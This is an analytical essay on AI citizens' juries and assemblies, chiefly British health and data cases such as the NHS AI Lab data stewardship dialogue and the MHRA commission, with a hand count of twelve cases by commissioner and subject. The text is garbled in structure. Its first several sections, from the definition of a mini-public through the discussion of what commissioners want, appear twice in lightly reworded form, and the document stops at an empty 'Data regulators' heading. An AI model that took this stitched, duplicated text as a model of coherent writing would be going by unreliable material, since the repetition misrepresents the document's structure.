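# Why data regulators, health services and city governments commission AI deliberations on privacy and bias

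## What an AI mini-public is and who decides its question

A mini-public is a group of lay people that mirrors a population. Its members learn about an issue, deliberate on it and report their conclusions. Citizens' juries, citizens' panels and citizens' assemblies are all mini-publics. Governments have used them since the 1980s on issues from climate policy to infrastructure spending, and several public bodies have convened them on artificial intelligence since the late 2010s. Many of these AI mini-publics have dealt with privacy, bias and the explanation of automated decisions.

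The standard way to choose members is by sortition, or lottery. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes guidance for governments, describes two stages. The convening authority first invites a very large number of people picked at random. A second draw among the volunteers then produces a group broadly representative of the public. An open call would instead attract the people with the most interest or the largest stake in the issue.

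Members then meet for an average of 3.7 full days spread over 6.6 weeks, according to Chwalisz's survey of such exercises for the OECD. Preparation often takes longer. Where the preparation time is known, 48% of cases needed 12 weeks or more before the members first met. During this preparation, somebody decides what the members will discuss.

### One commission, step by step

In 2022 the NHS AI Lab, a unit of the English health service, had set up national collections of medical images and needed a way to decide who could use patient data like this to develop AI. It also planned a research competition on the same problem, which specialists call data stewardship. Ipsos' *NHS AI Lab Public Dialogue on Data Stewardship* (2022) describes in unusual detail the public dialogue that the Lab then held.

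The Lab shared the cost with Sciencewise, a programme of the national research funder that helps government bodies hold public dialogues.

A commissioner has most control when setting the question. NHS AI Lab's *Governing the use of data for AI* gives its question as how access to data for AI purposes should be granted. The Lab was asking for help with the terms of access, and took it as given that some form of access would go ahead. It also wrote the project's objectives, two of which concerned its own next decisions: where to direct the next tranche of research funding and how to run the imaging databases.

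The Lab and Sciencewise hired a consortium of the polling company Ipsos, the Open Data Institute and Imperial College Health Partners to carry out the work. This is the usual arrangement. NHS England's *National public engagement on the use of health and care data* sets out much the same steps for a separate exercise: hire a supplier, have it recruit members of the public, bring in an independent evaluator and consult an external oversight group.

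A recruitment agency found the participants, using quotas agreed with the Lab. Forty-seven people stayed to the end and received £60 for each workshop. Most of the quotas were for ordinary characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and region, but the subject of the workshops also affected who was chosen. According to the appendices Ipsos published, recruiters sorted people by how much they worried about the NHS using health data, which produced 17 "data absolutists", 16 "data pragmatists" and 14 who were unconcerned. There was no matching quota for attitudes to AI.

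An oversight group of 13 specialists checked that the materials were accurate and balanced. Its members came from the health service, the British Medical Association, the data protection regulator and the office of the National Data Guardian, among others. They included the coordinator of medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records. The group held a fair range of opinions, and the Lab probably expected criticism from some members, but the range was limited to opinions about health data.

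The first witness was Natalie Banner, who also chaired the oversight group. She spoke for 15 minutes on the benefits, risks and law of using health data for research. A second witness had ten minutes to explain AI and the ethical issues in giving it access to data. Participants then discussed two case studies that the organisers had prepared, one on eye scans and one on screening for the causes of dementia and stroke. Facilitators asked how acceptable people found each example, so participants could object. But the OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* recommends that members also hear from experts and advocates they choose themselves.

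Ipsos reported that participants first associated AI research with illness, treatment and cures, and also with privacy and consent. Later they raised data leaks and algorithms that treat people worse because of their ethnicity or sex. The opening exercise asked people to write down whatever came to mind when they heard the words "health data for research". That prompt makes privacy a likely answer, and the exercise doesn't show what the same 47 people would have said to a different one, so these responses don't prove that privacy and bias are simply what the public cares about.

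### The reply, and the three roles behind it

In the last step, the commissioning authority responds to the mini-public's recommendations. Practitioners use the term "docking" for the link between a mini-public and an institution able to act on its conclusions. The OECD wants the authority to commit publicly to responding to the recommendations or acting on them, and to report on progress afterwards.

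A more recent British case, which has a reply on record, involves the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The agency regulates medical devices, including much of the AI that helps to diagnose or treat patients. In September 2025 it launched an expert advisory body to review the rules. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* describes this body as non-statutory. The Health Foundation, a charity, became its research partner. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes the workshops that followed in March and April 2026, held with 78 people online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff.

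The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. The full deliberative research came out the same day, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. The government responded on 6 October and accepted all 44 recommendations, as Robinson (2026) reported in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*.

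The government's acceptance of the recommendations doesn't show strong docking, because they were the experts' own and the 78 participants made none. The experts had drawn on evidence from more than 12,000 people as well as on the workshops. In a June statement from the MHRA (2026), the chair had promised that the research would directly influence their recommendations. It may have done so, but the government's acceptance can't show whether it did.

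A mini-public involves three roles, and one organisation can hold more than one of them. The commissioner orders the mini-public and approves its question, the funder supplies the money, and the delivery contractor recruits the members, designs the sessions and runs them. In the data stewardship dialogue, the NHS AI Lab was the commissioner and one of two funders, and the Ipsos consortium was the contractor. The device case involved a longer chain of organisations. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare states that it worked within existing government funding and that the MHRA, as its sponsor, oversaw the commissioning of research, yet Ipsos's client was the Health Foundation. Participedia's *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that the UK's data protection regulator and a patient-safety research centre jointly commissioned and funded two juries.

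When people say that "who pays" decides the subject, they usually mean the commissioner, because it can veto the question. The usual safeguards do little to limit this power. The OECD recommends that a team at arm's length from the authority run the process and have the final say on process decisions. This protects the members from interference while they work, but the authority has already chosen the public problem they are working on.

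Sometimes the subject narrows before a dialogue has a commissioner. RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, has a working group that prioritises among the issues, types of AI and applications that public dialogue could cover, and commissions small research projects. One member is the Sciencewise specialist Diane Beddoes, whom Ipsos also thanks for advice on the data stewardship dialogue. Few people advise on these exercises, and their habits could shape the subjects, whoever the commissioner is.

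### Present harms and frontier risk

An AI mini-public might discuss present harms or frontier risk. Present harms come from AI systems already in use, such as intrusions on privacy, biased decisions and unexplained decisions. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems, including misuse that causes mass casualties and the loss of human control over the systems.

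The boundary between present harms and frontier risk can mislead, because people use some of the same words for both. Participants in the Ipsos workshops for the Health Foundation wanted human oversight of medical AI, above all in diagnosis. They meant that a clinician should check the tool's output, which is a concern about present harms. Frontier risk involves systems that people can no longer correct or switch off, and a mini-public that asks for "human control" has not discussed it unless somebody put that possibility to its members. Inaccurate diagnosis is also a present harm, although it has little to do with privacy or bias.

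### The claim and how to test it

The claim that the commissioner explains the focus on present harms has two parts. The first is that most AI mini-publics were commissioned by bodies whose remits, meaning the purposes and powers that law or a founding document gives a public body, cover data protection, health, policing or equality. The second is that those remits explain what the mini-publics discussed, so different commissioners would have produced different discussions.

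The best-known collection of deliberative exercises, which Chwalisz assembled for the OECD, holds 289 cases. It includes only exercises that a public authority initiated and that decision makers had agreed to answer or act on, so every commissioner in it is a public authority. A fair count of who commissions these exercises also has to look for those ordered by companies, charities and universities.

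It is harder to establish that a commissioner's remit causes its choice of subject. When a health body holds a dialogue about health data, public concern or the state of the technology at the time could have led to the same subject. More useful evidence comes from comparing the questions that different commissioners put to similar people, or that one commissioner asks when it faces different decisions. A match between remit and subject is also no evidence of anything improper, because the guidance recommends it. The OECD asks for a clear task linked to a defined public problem, and *Before the Assembly*, DemocracyNext's guide to running citizens' assemblies, treats influence on public decisions as the most important thing to secure.

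The two health cases offer a little evidence that a commissioner's responsibilities shape the subject of the deliberation. The NHS AI Lab was responsible for image databases, and its participants discussed access to data. The MHRA is responsible for the safety of devices, and the public research for its advisory body covered what regulators should prioritise and what would build trust in regulation (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026, *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*). Accuracy was the participants' top priority. But these are only two cases, nearly four years apart, and AI changed a good deal in between.

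Commissioners may also want different things from a deliberation. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, described what political, corporate and independent commissioners want. Their aims differ probably because their positions do. A minister or regulator has a decision to defend, and a company has products and a reputation to consider. A foundation or university has more freedom to choose its subject but must persuade somebody else to act on the result. The account is practitioners' judgement and does not measure how often any of these motives decided a question. It is still worth taking seriously as a source of hypotheses, because Connected by Data's staff know the field from inside (its research director sat on the stakeholder group for the NHS AI Lab's dialogue).

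There are at least three ways in which the payer could matter, and they call for different evidence.

The law may limit what a body can ask. A regulator that spends money outside its functions risks a legal challenge, so a cautious one will stay well within them. Evidence for this explanation would include statutes that tie research and consultation to narrow functions, and bodies with wider powers choosing wider subjects. The explanation would be weaker if bodies with wide powers kept choosing narrow subjects anyway. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology deals with AI policy in general, yet the dialogue it supported in *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) was about skills. One dialogue is weak evidence, since a department can hold others.

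Alternatively, a body may ask a narrow question because it will pay only for answers it can use. Even if the law permitted a broad question, the commissioner would see no point in asking it, because it could do nothing with the reply. If this explanation is right, the question should clearly serve a pending decision. The NHS AI Lab fits well, because it meant to write the findings into the terms of reference of its research competition. Evidence against the explanation would include commissioners who paid for open-ended discussion with no decision in view, or a body that faced a decision about frontier risk but convened people on privacy instead. ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, is an awkward case. It has no regulatory decisions to take, but it organised its public dialogue around health, education, policing and energy because those matched the government's declared missions.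 It seems to have been looking for answers that somebody else could use.

Commissioners may avoid questions that challenge their plans, and politicians have some reason to. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* recounts that South Australia's government put a proposed nuclear waste facility to a citizens' jury, which came out against it. The state had convened no other jury by the time of that review.

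## What an AI mini-public is and who decides its question

A mini-public is a group of lay people who together mirror a population. They learn about an issue, deliberate on it and report their conclusions. Citizens' juries, panels and assemblies are all mini-publics. Governments have used them since the 1980s on matters including climate policy and infrastructure spending, and since the late 2010s some public bodies have convened them on artificial intelligence. Many of the AI exercises have dealt with privacy, bias and the explanation of automated decisions.

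The standard way to choose members is by lottery, known as sortition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes guidance for governments, describes two stages. The convening authority invites a very large random selection of people, and a second draw among the volunteers produces a group broadly representative of the public. An open call would instead attract the people with the most interest or the largest stake in the issue.

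Members then meet for an average of 3.7 full days spread over 6.6 weeks, according to Chwalisz's survey of such exercises for the OECD. Preparation often takes longer, lasting 12 weeks or more in 48% of the cases where its length is known. During that time, someone decides what the members will discuss.

### One commission, step by step

The NHS AI Lab, a unit of the English health service, had set up national collections of medical images. In 2022 it needed a way to decide who could use patient data like this to develop AI, and it planned a research competition on the same problem, which specialists call data stewardship. Ipsos' *NHS AI Lab Public Dialogue on Data Stewardship* (2022) documents in unusual detail the public dialogue that followed.

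The Lab shared the cost with Sciencewise, the national research funder's programme for helping government bodies hold public dialogues.

A commissioner has most control when setting the question. NHS AI Lab's *Governing the use of data for AI* gives its question as how access to data for AI purposes should be granted. By asking "how", the Lab assumed that some form of access would go ahead and sought help with its terms. The Lab also wrote the project's objectives, two of which concerned its own next decisions about where to put research funding and how to run the imaging databases.

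The Lab and Sciencewise hired a consortium of the polling company Ipsos, the Open Data Institute and Imperial College Health Partners to carry out the work. This is a common arrangement. NHS England's *National public engagement on the use of health and care data* sets out much the same steps for a separate exercise: procure a supplier, have it recruit members of the public, bring in an independent evaluator and consult an external oversight group.

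The consortium agreed quotas with the Lab, and a recruitment agency found people to fill them. Forty-seven stayed to the end and received £60 for each workshop. Most of the quotas covered ordinary characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and region. The appendices Ipsos published show that there was also a quota for how much people worried about the NHS using health data, so the subject of the workshops influenced who was chosen. The final group had 17 "data absolutists", 16 "data pragmatists" and 14 who were unconcerned. There was no matching quota for attitudes to AI.

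An oversight group of 13 specialists checked that the materials were accurate and balanced. Its members came from the health service, the British Medical Association, the data protection regulator and the office of the National Data Guardian, among others. They included the coordinator of medConfidential, which campaigns for the confidentiality of medical records. The Lab probably expected criticism from some of them. The group represented a fair range of opinion, but only about health data.

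Natalie Banner, who chaired the oversight group, was also the first witness. She spoke for 15 minutes on the benefits, risks and law of using health data for research. A second speaker had ten minutes to explain AI and the ethical issues in giving it access to data. Participants then discussed two case studies that the organisers had prepared, one on eye scans and one on screening for the causes of dementia and stroke. Facilitators asked how acceptable people found each example, so participants could object. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* goes further and recommends that members also hear from experts and advocates they choose themselves.

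Ipsos reported that participants initially associated AI research with illness, treatment and cures, and also with privacy and consent. Later they raised data leaks, and algorithms that treat people worse because of their ethnicity or sex. The opening exercise asked people to write down whatever came to mind when they heard the words "health data for research", which made privacy a likely answer. Nobody can tell from this exercise how the same 47 people would have responded to a different one, so their responses don't prove that privacy and bias are simply what the public cares about.

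### The reply, and the three roles behind it

In the last step, the commissioning authority replies to the mini-public's recommendations. This reply depends on docking, the link between a mini-public and an institution able to act on its conclusions. The OECD wants the authority to commit publicly to responding to the recommendations or acting on them, and to report on progress afterwards.

A more recent British case has a reply on record. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, including much of the AI that helps to diagnose or treat patients. In September 2025 it launched an expert advisory body to review the rules. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* describes the body as non-statutory. The Health Foundation, a charity, became its research partner. Workshops followed in March and April 2026 with 78 people,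 online and in person, in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, according to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September. The in-depth deliberative research came out the same day, according to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. The government responded on 6 October in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). It accepted all 44 recommendations, according to Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026).

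The docking may be weaker than it looks, because the recommendations were the experts' own and drew on evidence from more than 12,000 people as well as on the workshops. In a June statement from the MHRA (2026), the experts' chair promised that the research would directly influence their recommendations. It may have done so, but the government's acceptance doesn't show whether it did, because the government was responding to the experts' text and not to the conclusions of the 78 participants.

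It can be hard to tell who paid for a mini-public, so it helps to distinguish three roles. The commissioner orders the mini-public and approves its question, the funder supplies the money, and the delivery contractor recruits the members and designs and runs the sessions. In the data stewardship dialogue, the NHS AI Lab was the commissioner and one of two funders, and the Ipsos consortium was the contractor. The medical device case involved more bodies. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare states that it worked within existing government funding and that its sponsor, the MHRA, oversaw the commissioning of research, yet Ipsos's client was the Health Foundation. Bodies can also share a role. Participedia's *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that the UK's data protection regulator commissioned and funded two juries together with a patient-safety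 research centre.

When people say that "who pays" decides the subject, they usually mean the commissioner, since it can veto the question. The usual safeguards do little to limit this power. The OECD recommends that a team at arm's length from the authority run the process and have the final say on process decisions. This protects members from interference while they work, but by then the authority has already chosen the public problem they are working on.

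Sometimes the subject narrows before anyone has drafted a question. RAi UK, a research programme on responsible AI, has a working group that decides which issues, types of AI and applications to prioritise for public dialogue, and commissions small research projects. One member is the Sciencewise specialist Diane Beddoes, whom Ipsos also thanks for advice on the data stewardship dialogue. If, as that overlap suggests, only a few people advise on these exercises, their habits could shape the choice of subjects regardless of who pays.

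### Present harms and frontier risk

An AI mini-public might discuss present harms or frontier risk. Present harms come from AI systems already in use, such as intrusions on privacy and biased or unexplained decisions. Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI systems, including loss of human control over them and misuse that causes mass casualties.

Present harms and frontier risk can be confused because people use some of the same words for both. Ipsos found that participants in the Health Foundation's workshops wanted human oversight of medical AI, above all in diagnosis. They saw AI as a tool to support clinicians and wanted a clinician to stay in charge of it. This is a concern about present harms, which include inaccurate diagnosis even where it has nothing to do with privacy or bias. Frontier risk concerns systems that people can no longer correct or switch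 off, and a mini-public that asks for "human control" has discussed it only if somebody raised that possibility.

### The claim and how to test it

The claim that AI mini-publics focus on present harms because of who pays for them has two parts. The first, which can be checked by counting, is that bodies with remits for data protection, health, policing or equality commissioned most of them. A remit is the set of purposes and powers that law or a founding document gives a public body. The second is that those remits explain what the mini-publics discussed, so different commissioners would have produced different discussions.

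Chwalisz describes a large collection of 289 deliberative exercises, limited to those that a public authority had initiated and that decision makers had agreed to answer or act on. Because of these criteria, a count of commissioners in a collection like this will show only public authorities. A fair count also has to include exercises commissioned by companies, charities and universities.

It is harder to establish that a commissioner's remit causes its choice of subject. Guidance recommends that the two match, so there is nothing improper about a health body holding a dialogue on health data. The OECD asks for a clear task linked to a defined public problem, and DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide to running citizens' assemblies, treats influence on public decisions as the most important thing to secure. But a match doesn't show that the remit determined the subject, since public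 concern or the state of the technology at the time could have led to the same choice. It is more useful to compare different commissioners asking similar people, or one commissioner facing different decisions.

In the two health cases, the subject of the deliberation matched the organisation's responsibilities. The NHS AI Lab was responsible for image databases, and its participants discussed access to data. The MHRA is responsible for the safety of devices. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) explain in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* that the deliberation for the MHRA's advisory body explored what regulators should prioritise and what would build public trust in regulation. Accuracy came out as the top priority. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and they were nearly four years apart, during which AI changed a good deal.

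Commissioners may also want different things from a deliberation. In 2024 Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, described the motives of political, corporate and independent commissioners separately. Their motives plausibly differ because a minister or regulator has a decision to defend, while a company has products and a reputation to protect. A foundation or university has more freedom to choose its subject, but must persuade somebody else to act on the result. The account is a good source of hypotheses because Connected by Data's staff know the field from inside (its research director sat on the stakeholder group for the NHS AI Lab's dialogue). However, it rests on their judgement as practitioners and does not measure how often any of these motives decided a question.

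There are at least three ways in which the payer could matter, and they call for different evidence.

The law may limit what a body can ask. A regulator that spends money outside its functions risks a legal challenge, so a cautious one will stay well inside them. This explanation would be more plausible if statutes tied research and consultation to narrow functions, and if bodies with wider powers chose wider subjects. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) describes a public dialogue on skills that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology supported, even though the department deals with AI policy in general. That counts against the explanation, but only weakly, since a department can hold other dialogues.

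Another possibility is that a body pays only for answers it can use. Even if the law permitted a broad question, the commissioner would see no point in asking it if it couldn't act on the answer. If this is right, the question should visibly serve a pending decision. The NHS AI Lab fits well, because it meant to write the findings into the terms of reference of its research competition. Evidence against this explanation would include commissioners that paid for open-ended discussion with no decision in view, or a body that faced a decision about frontier risk but convened people on privacy instead. Universities are an awkward case, because a programme such as ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, has no regulatory decisions to make. Its public dialogue covered health, education, policing and energy, which all relate to the government's declared missions, so it seems to have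 been looking for answers that somebody else could use.

Commissioners may avoid questions that challenge their plans, and politicians have some reason to. A citizens' jury in South Australia opposed a proposed nuclear waste facility, and *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* records that the state had convened no jury since. But the case is also partly evidence against this explanation, because the government had put a contentious plan of its own to the public. A draft from which a commissioner had removed an unwelcome question would be stronger evidence for it. Examples of commissioners asking whether to go ahead with a plan at all, and publishing a hostile answer, would weaken it.

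It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a commissioner has narrowed a question to avoid challenge or to get answers it can use. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare concluded from its evidence that the central question was under what conditions to use AI in healthcare, not whether to use it. A critic could call that evasion, but the government had already committed to AI in the health service, and a regulator has little use for opinions on a decision ministers have already made. Knowing whether the larger question was still open when the commissioner drafted the narrower one would distinguish the two explanations.

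## A count of AI mini-publics by commissioner and subject

In a hand count of twelve AI mini-publics, universities and charities commissioned seven and public authorities commissioned five. Bodies responsible for data protection, health, policing or equality accounted for four of those five, if local government is included in the group. The count therefore supports the first part of the claim, that these bodies commissioned most AI mini-publics, only among those commissioned by public authorities.

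### Earlier lists and reviews

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI mini-publics by commissioner. The closest is *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023), a review of public attitudes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on data and AI. The review draws on nine deliberative processes, 14 representative surveys and a handful of interview, focus-group and peer-research studies. Most of the evidence is British. Written for policymakers around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit, the review groups its findings by what people thought about AI.

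*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) found "only a few instances" of deliberation about the development of AI systems and cited six publications. Three of those concern data in general. Two others, one on the UK data protection regulator's juries and one on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, appear to describe the same pair of juries, so counting publications may count some juries twice.

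The OECD's database is far larger, with 733 cases from 34 countries between 1979 and 2023. OECD's *Innovative public participation* reports that 32% of cases dealt with the green agenda but gives no figure for AI. Most of the AI cases below took place after the period the database covers. Like Chwalisz's earlier collection, the database covers public authorities' exercises, according to OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*.

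Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more direct democracy, keeps a broader list, *Citizens' assemblies worldwide*, which gives the place and subject of each assembly but not the commissioner. Three of its national entries mention AI: a community jury on AI in health in Australia, a panel on AI and the EU in Belgium, and an assembly on AI in Germany. The German entry probably doesn't refer to a federal government exercise. *Federal citizens' assemblies* counts 49 federal mini-publics in Germany since 1982, and the recent ones it highlights are on subjects such as tax, schools, nutrition and disinformation.

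### What counts as a case

The count includes a case only if its participants were lay people chosen for diversity, they had time to learn about the subject, AI was the main subject, and the exercise led to a written result. Two juries under one commission count as one case.

Each case then gets a code for its commissioner's remit: data protection, health, police or local government, equality, general government, security, university or charity, or company. The first four are called "regulators and public services" below. A second code records whether the commissioner's question included frontier risk, and a mention by a witness does not count.

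These conditions exclude several exercises that look similar:

- Taiwan's digital ministry commissioned two workshops on generative AI in 2023, but most participants had a background in technology, according to Participedia's *When AI Meets Governance*.
- An event in Edinburgh in 2026 brought together 99 people for a day. University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes it as a stakeholder assembly.
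- France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council, known as CESE, drew twelve citizens by lot to sit on its temporary AI commission. They worked alongside the council's own members and did not form a separate body.
- The city authority in Nantes held a public debate on AI that Nantes Métropole (2025) meant for a broad audience, whether expert or merely curious.

The line between a citizens' convention and similar exercises is not sharp. Montpellier Méditerranée Métropole's *Conseil citoyen au cœur du débat de l'I.A* (2023) called the authority's convention a first in France. But Ville de Paris' *Paris, l'IA et la participation citoyenne* (2024) records that a Montpellier deputy mayor later told Paris councillors that Rennes had held something close to a citizens' convention on algorithms.

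### The cases

A dash marks a missing detail. Where the date of the meetings is uncertain, the year is that of the published result.

| Year | Country | Commissioner | Funder | Remit | Question or subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | UK | Information Commissioner's Office, with a patient-safety research centre | The same two bodies | Data protection | Accuracy of AI decisions against explanation of them | Two juries |
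| 2021 | UK | Ada Lovelace Institute | – | University or charity | Biometric technology | – |
| 2022 | UK | NHS AI Lab | NHS AI Lab and Sciencewise | Health | How to grant access to data for AI purposes | 47 |
| 2022 | Germany | Stuttgart Media University | – | University or charity | AI in care and in recruitment | – |
| 2023–24 | France | Montpellier metropolitan authority | – | Local government | What kind of AI should serve residents and the area | 40 |
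| 2024 | UK | ai@cam, University of Cambridge | – | University or charity | AI in health, education, policing and energy | – |
| 2025 | Germany | RHET AI research centre, Tübingen | Volkswagen Foundation | University or charity | AI and freedom | 40 |
| By 2025 | Belgium | Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Brussel | – | University or charity | AI that rations electricity in a shortage | About 20 |
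| 2025 | Switzerland | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva | – | University or charity | AI in general; members chose the issues | 40 |
| 2026 | UK | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | – | General government | Skills for life and work with AI | – |
| 2026 | UK | Health Foundation | Health Foundation | University or charity | Priorities for regulating AI in health care | 78 |
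| 2026 | US | Snohomish County, Washington | – | Local government | How the county administration should use AI | 29 |

The Montpellier convention, the EPFL assembly and the Snohomish assembly plainly qualify as mini-publics, while some other entries are less certain. An independent firm drew the Montpellier members by lot to reflect the area's population, and the members wrote the formal opinion in Montpellier Méditerranée Métropole's *Quelle intelligence artificielle au service des habitants et du territoire ?* (2024). EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the weighted lottery that the Swiss organisers used. The Snohomish members deliberated for around 40 hours and sent the county council a final report, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*.

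Schild's *Finally having a say on AI* describes the later of the two German assemblies, in which 40 randomly selected residents of Baden-Württemberg met over several months. The date comes from a March 2025 press release by Universität Tübingen (2025). The source for the earlier assembly, Hochschule der Medien Stuttgart's *Demokratie-Experiment* (2022), is an announcement from four days before the start, so the count assumes that a written result followed. Mehr Demokratie's worldwide list includes an unnamed German assembly that may well be one of these two, so counting it separately would risk a duplicate.

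Including the Ada Lovelace Institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council is another judgement call. Some biometric technology, such as fingerprint checks, involves little AI, but the council also discussed systems that identify people in the street, and Field Reid and colleagues treat the council as evidence on AI. Removing it would raise the share for regulators and public services from four in twelve to four in eleven.

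The Health Foundation's workshops are the hardest case to code, because the charity was Ipsos's client but the medical device regulator oversaw the commissioning of research. The table lists the client as the commissioner. Readers who consider the regulator the real commissioner would count the case under health instead.

### How far the share moves

Universities or charities commissioned seven of the twelve cases, local government bodies two, and a data protection body, a health body and a general government body one each. No police force, equality body, security agency or company commissioned any.

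The next table shows the share for regulators and public services under different rules. In the right-hand column, the medical device regulator counts as the commissioner of the Health Foundation's workshops.

| Rule | Workshops coded as charity | Workshops coded as health |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve cases | 4 of 12 (33%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Local government left out of the group | 2 of 12 (17%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
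| NHS AI Lab dialogue dropped, as a health-data case | 3 of 11 (27%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Three more health-data exercises added | At most 7 of 15 (47%) | At most 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Australian and Belgian cases added | At most 6 of 14 (43%) | At most 7 of 14 (50%) |
| The four excluded exercises listed above added | 5 of 16 (31%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Public authorities only | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

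Including health data makes a noticeable difference because it adds three exercises, which are NHS England's public engagement on health and care data, an Irish jury on health information, and a jury in Singapore on sharing data with industry for precision medicine. None had AI as its main subject, but a looser count might include them because AI developers need such data. Mehr Demokratie's list doesn't name the commissioners of the Irish and Singaporean juries, so both are counted here as commissioned by health bodies. Even then, regulators and public services reach a majority only if the Health Foundation's workshops also count as a health body's work. The figures for the Australian and Belgian cases rest on the same generous assumption, and there the share reaches only half.

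Counting by funder instead of commissioner changes little. The table names a funder for only four cases. If every other commissioner paid for its own exercise, regulators and public services funded four of the twelve, or three if the NHS AI Lab's dialogue is counted under Sciencewise, which shared the cost. Fuller funding records could change the count more than any coding decision, because universities often run such projects on outside grants. The Tübingen assembly, for example, received money from the Volkswagen Foundation, a research funder.

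The result depends most on whether the count includes universities and charities. If it covers only public authorities, as the OECD's approach does, regulators and public services dominate, with the UK science department as the only exception. But the claim is about who pays for AI mini-publics in general. When all funders are included, regulators and public services did not pay for most of these twelve.

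McKay, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK*, give some independent support for the larger role of universities. Drawing on the political theorist Albert Dzur, they write that academic researchers and think tanks usually design citizen forums, as one-off experiments. But a health body that hired academics to run a jury would still be the commissioner.

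### Subjects and frontier risk

All four regulators and public services asked about matters within their own responsibilities. The data protection regulator asked about explaining decisions, the NHS AI Lab about access to data, and the two local authorities about AI in their own area or administration. Including the medical device regulator would make it five out of five. The second part of the claim predicts this pattern, although guidance to commissioners also recommends choosing such subjects.

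Universities and charities commissioned mini-publics on a wider range of subjects, from recruitment to electricity rationing. None of the twelve mini-publics in the count had a question that included frontier risk. EPFL's came closest, because its members could choose their own issues and the organisers' earlier survey had asked about uncontrollable AI.

The seven commissioners without a narrow remit didn't ask about frontier risk either, which suggests that narrow remits are not the main reason for its neglect. But the evidence is thin. If one AI mini-public in five included frontier risk in its question, a random sample of twelve would still contain none of them about 7% of the time, and these twelve are not a random sample.

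Only three of the twelve mini-publics had questions mainly about privacy, bias or explanation: the regulator's juries on explanation, the council on biometrics and the NHS AI Lab's dialogue on data. All three took place before the end of 2022. Later questions were mostly about where and how to use AI, but members still raised privacy and bias in their answers. In Montpellier and Snohomish, for example, they asked for data protection and checks on bias. A count of recommendations would therefore show more attention to these harms than a count of questions does.

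### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four of the cases came before it: the two juries of 2019, the biometrics council, the NHS AI Lab's dialogue and the Stuttgart assembly. The other eight came afterwards, though the Brussels jury's exact date is uncertain. It probably belongs in the later group, because the researchers used generative AI to make images for the jurors and submitted their paper in July 2025.

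Regulators and public services commissioned two of the four earlier cases and two of the eight later ones, or three of the eight if the Health Foundation's workshops are counted. These numbers are too small to establish a decline. Eight commissioners chose their questions after ChatGPT had made AI a subject of general argument, so the absence of frontier risk can't be explained only by cases that predate capable chatbots. The two local authorities both asked about AI in their own area, even though Montpellier had banned its staff from using ChatGPT and press reports about ChatGPT's use in local government had prompted the Snohomish assembly.

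### What the count probably misses

This count covers only twelve cases, drawn from incomplete lists. Five more cases from regulators and public services, with none from anyone else, would give those bodies a majority. Three would be enough if the Health Foundation's workshops count as health. That many could plausibly exist, because a university has good reason to publish a paper or press release about its assembly, while a hospital trust or police force may put the results in an internal report that no international list includes.

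The table omits the deliberative forums that technology companies have begun to organise, some of them on AI. Including company cases would push the share the other way.

The cases are also concentrated in Europe, with six from Britain, five from elsewhere in Europe and one from the United States. The only regulators or public services outside Britain are the two local authorities, so the table has no data protection regulator or health service from any other country. No case comes from Asia, Africa or Latin America. The closest Asian candidate, in Taiwan, failed the test on lay participants.

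The cases are also not fully independent. Ipsos ran both the NHS AI Lab's dialogue and the Health Foundation's workshops, a third of the British cases, and shared methods and advisers could make their questions similar.

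## What the law asks of data regulators, health services, cities and police

British law largely limits a data regulator to matters involving personal data, but it lets health ministers and English councils pay for mini-publics on much wider subjects. It also requires several public bodies to seek people's views, though it hardly ever requires them to use a mini-public.

A body created by statute can do only what statute allows and whatever is reasonably incidental to it, a rule the House of Lords set out in a railway case in 1880. It therefore cannot spend money on a deliberation outside its powers, even if no Act forbids the spending. A duty to consult on one subject gives officials a ready reason to spend money on it. They can still choose other subjects within the body's powers, but they have to find their own reasons for doing so.

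### Data regulators

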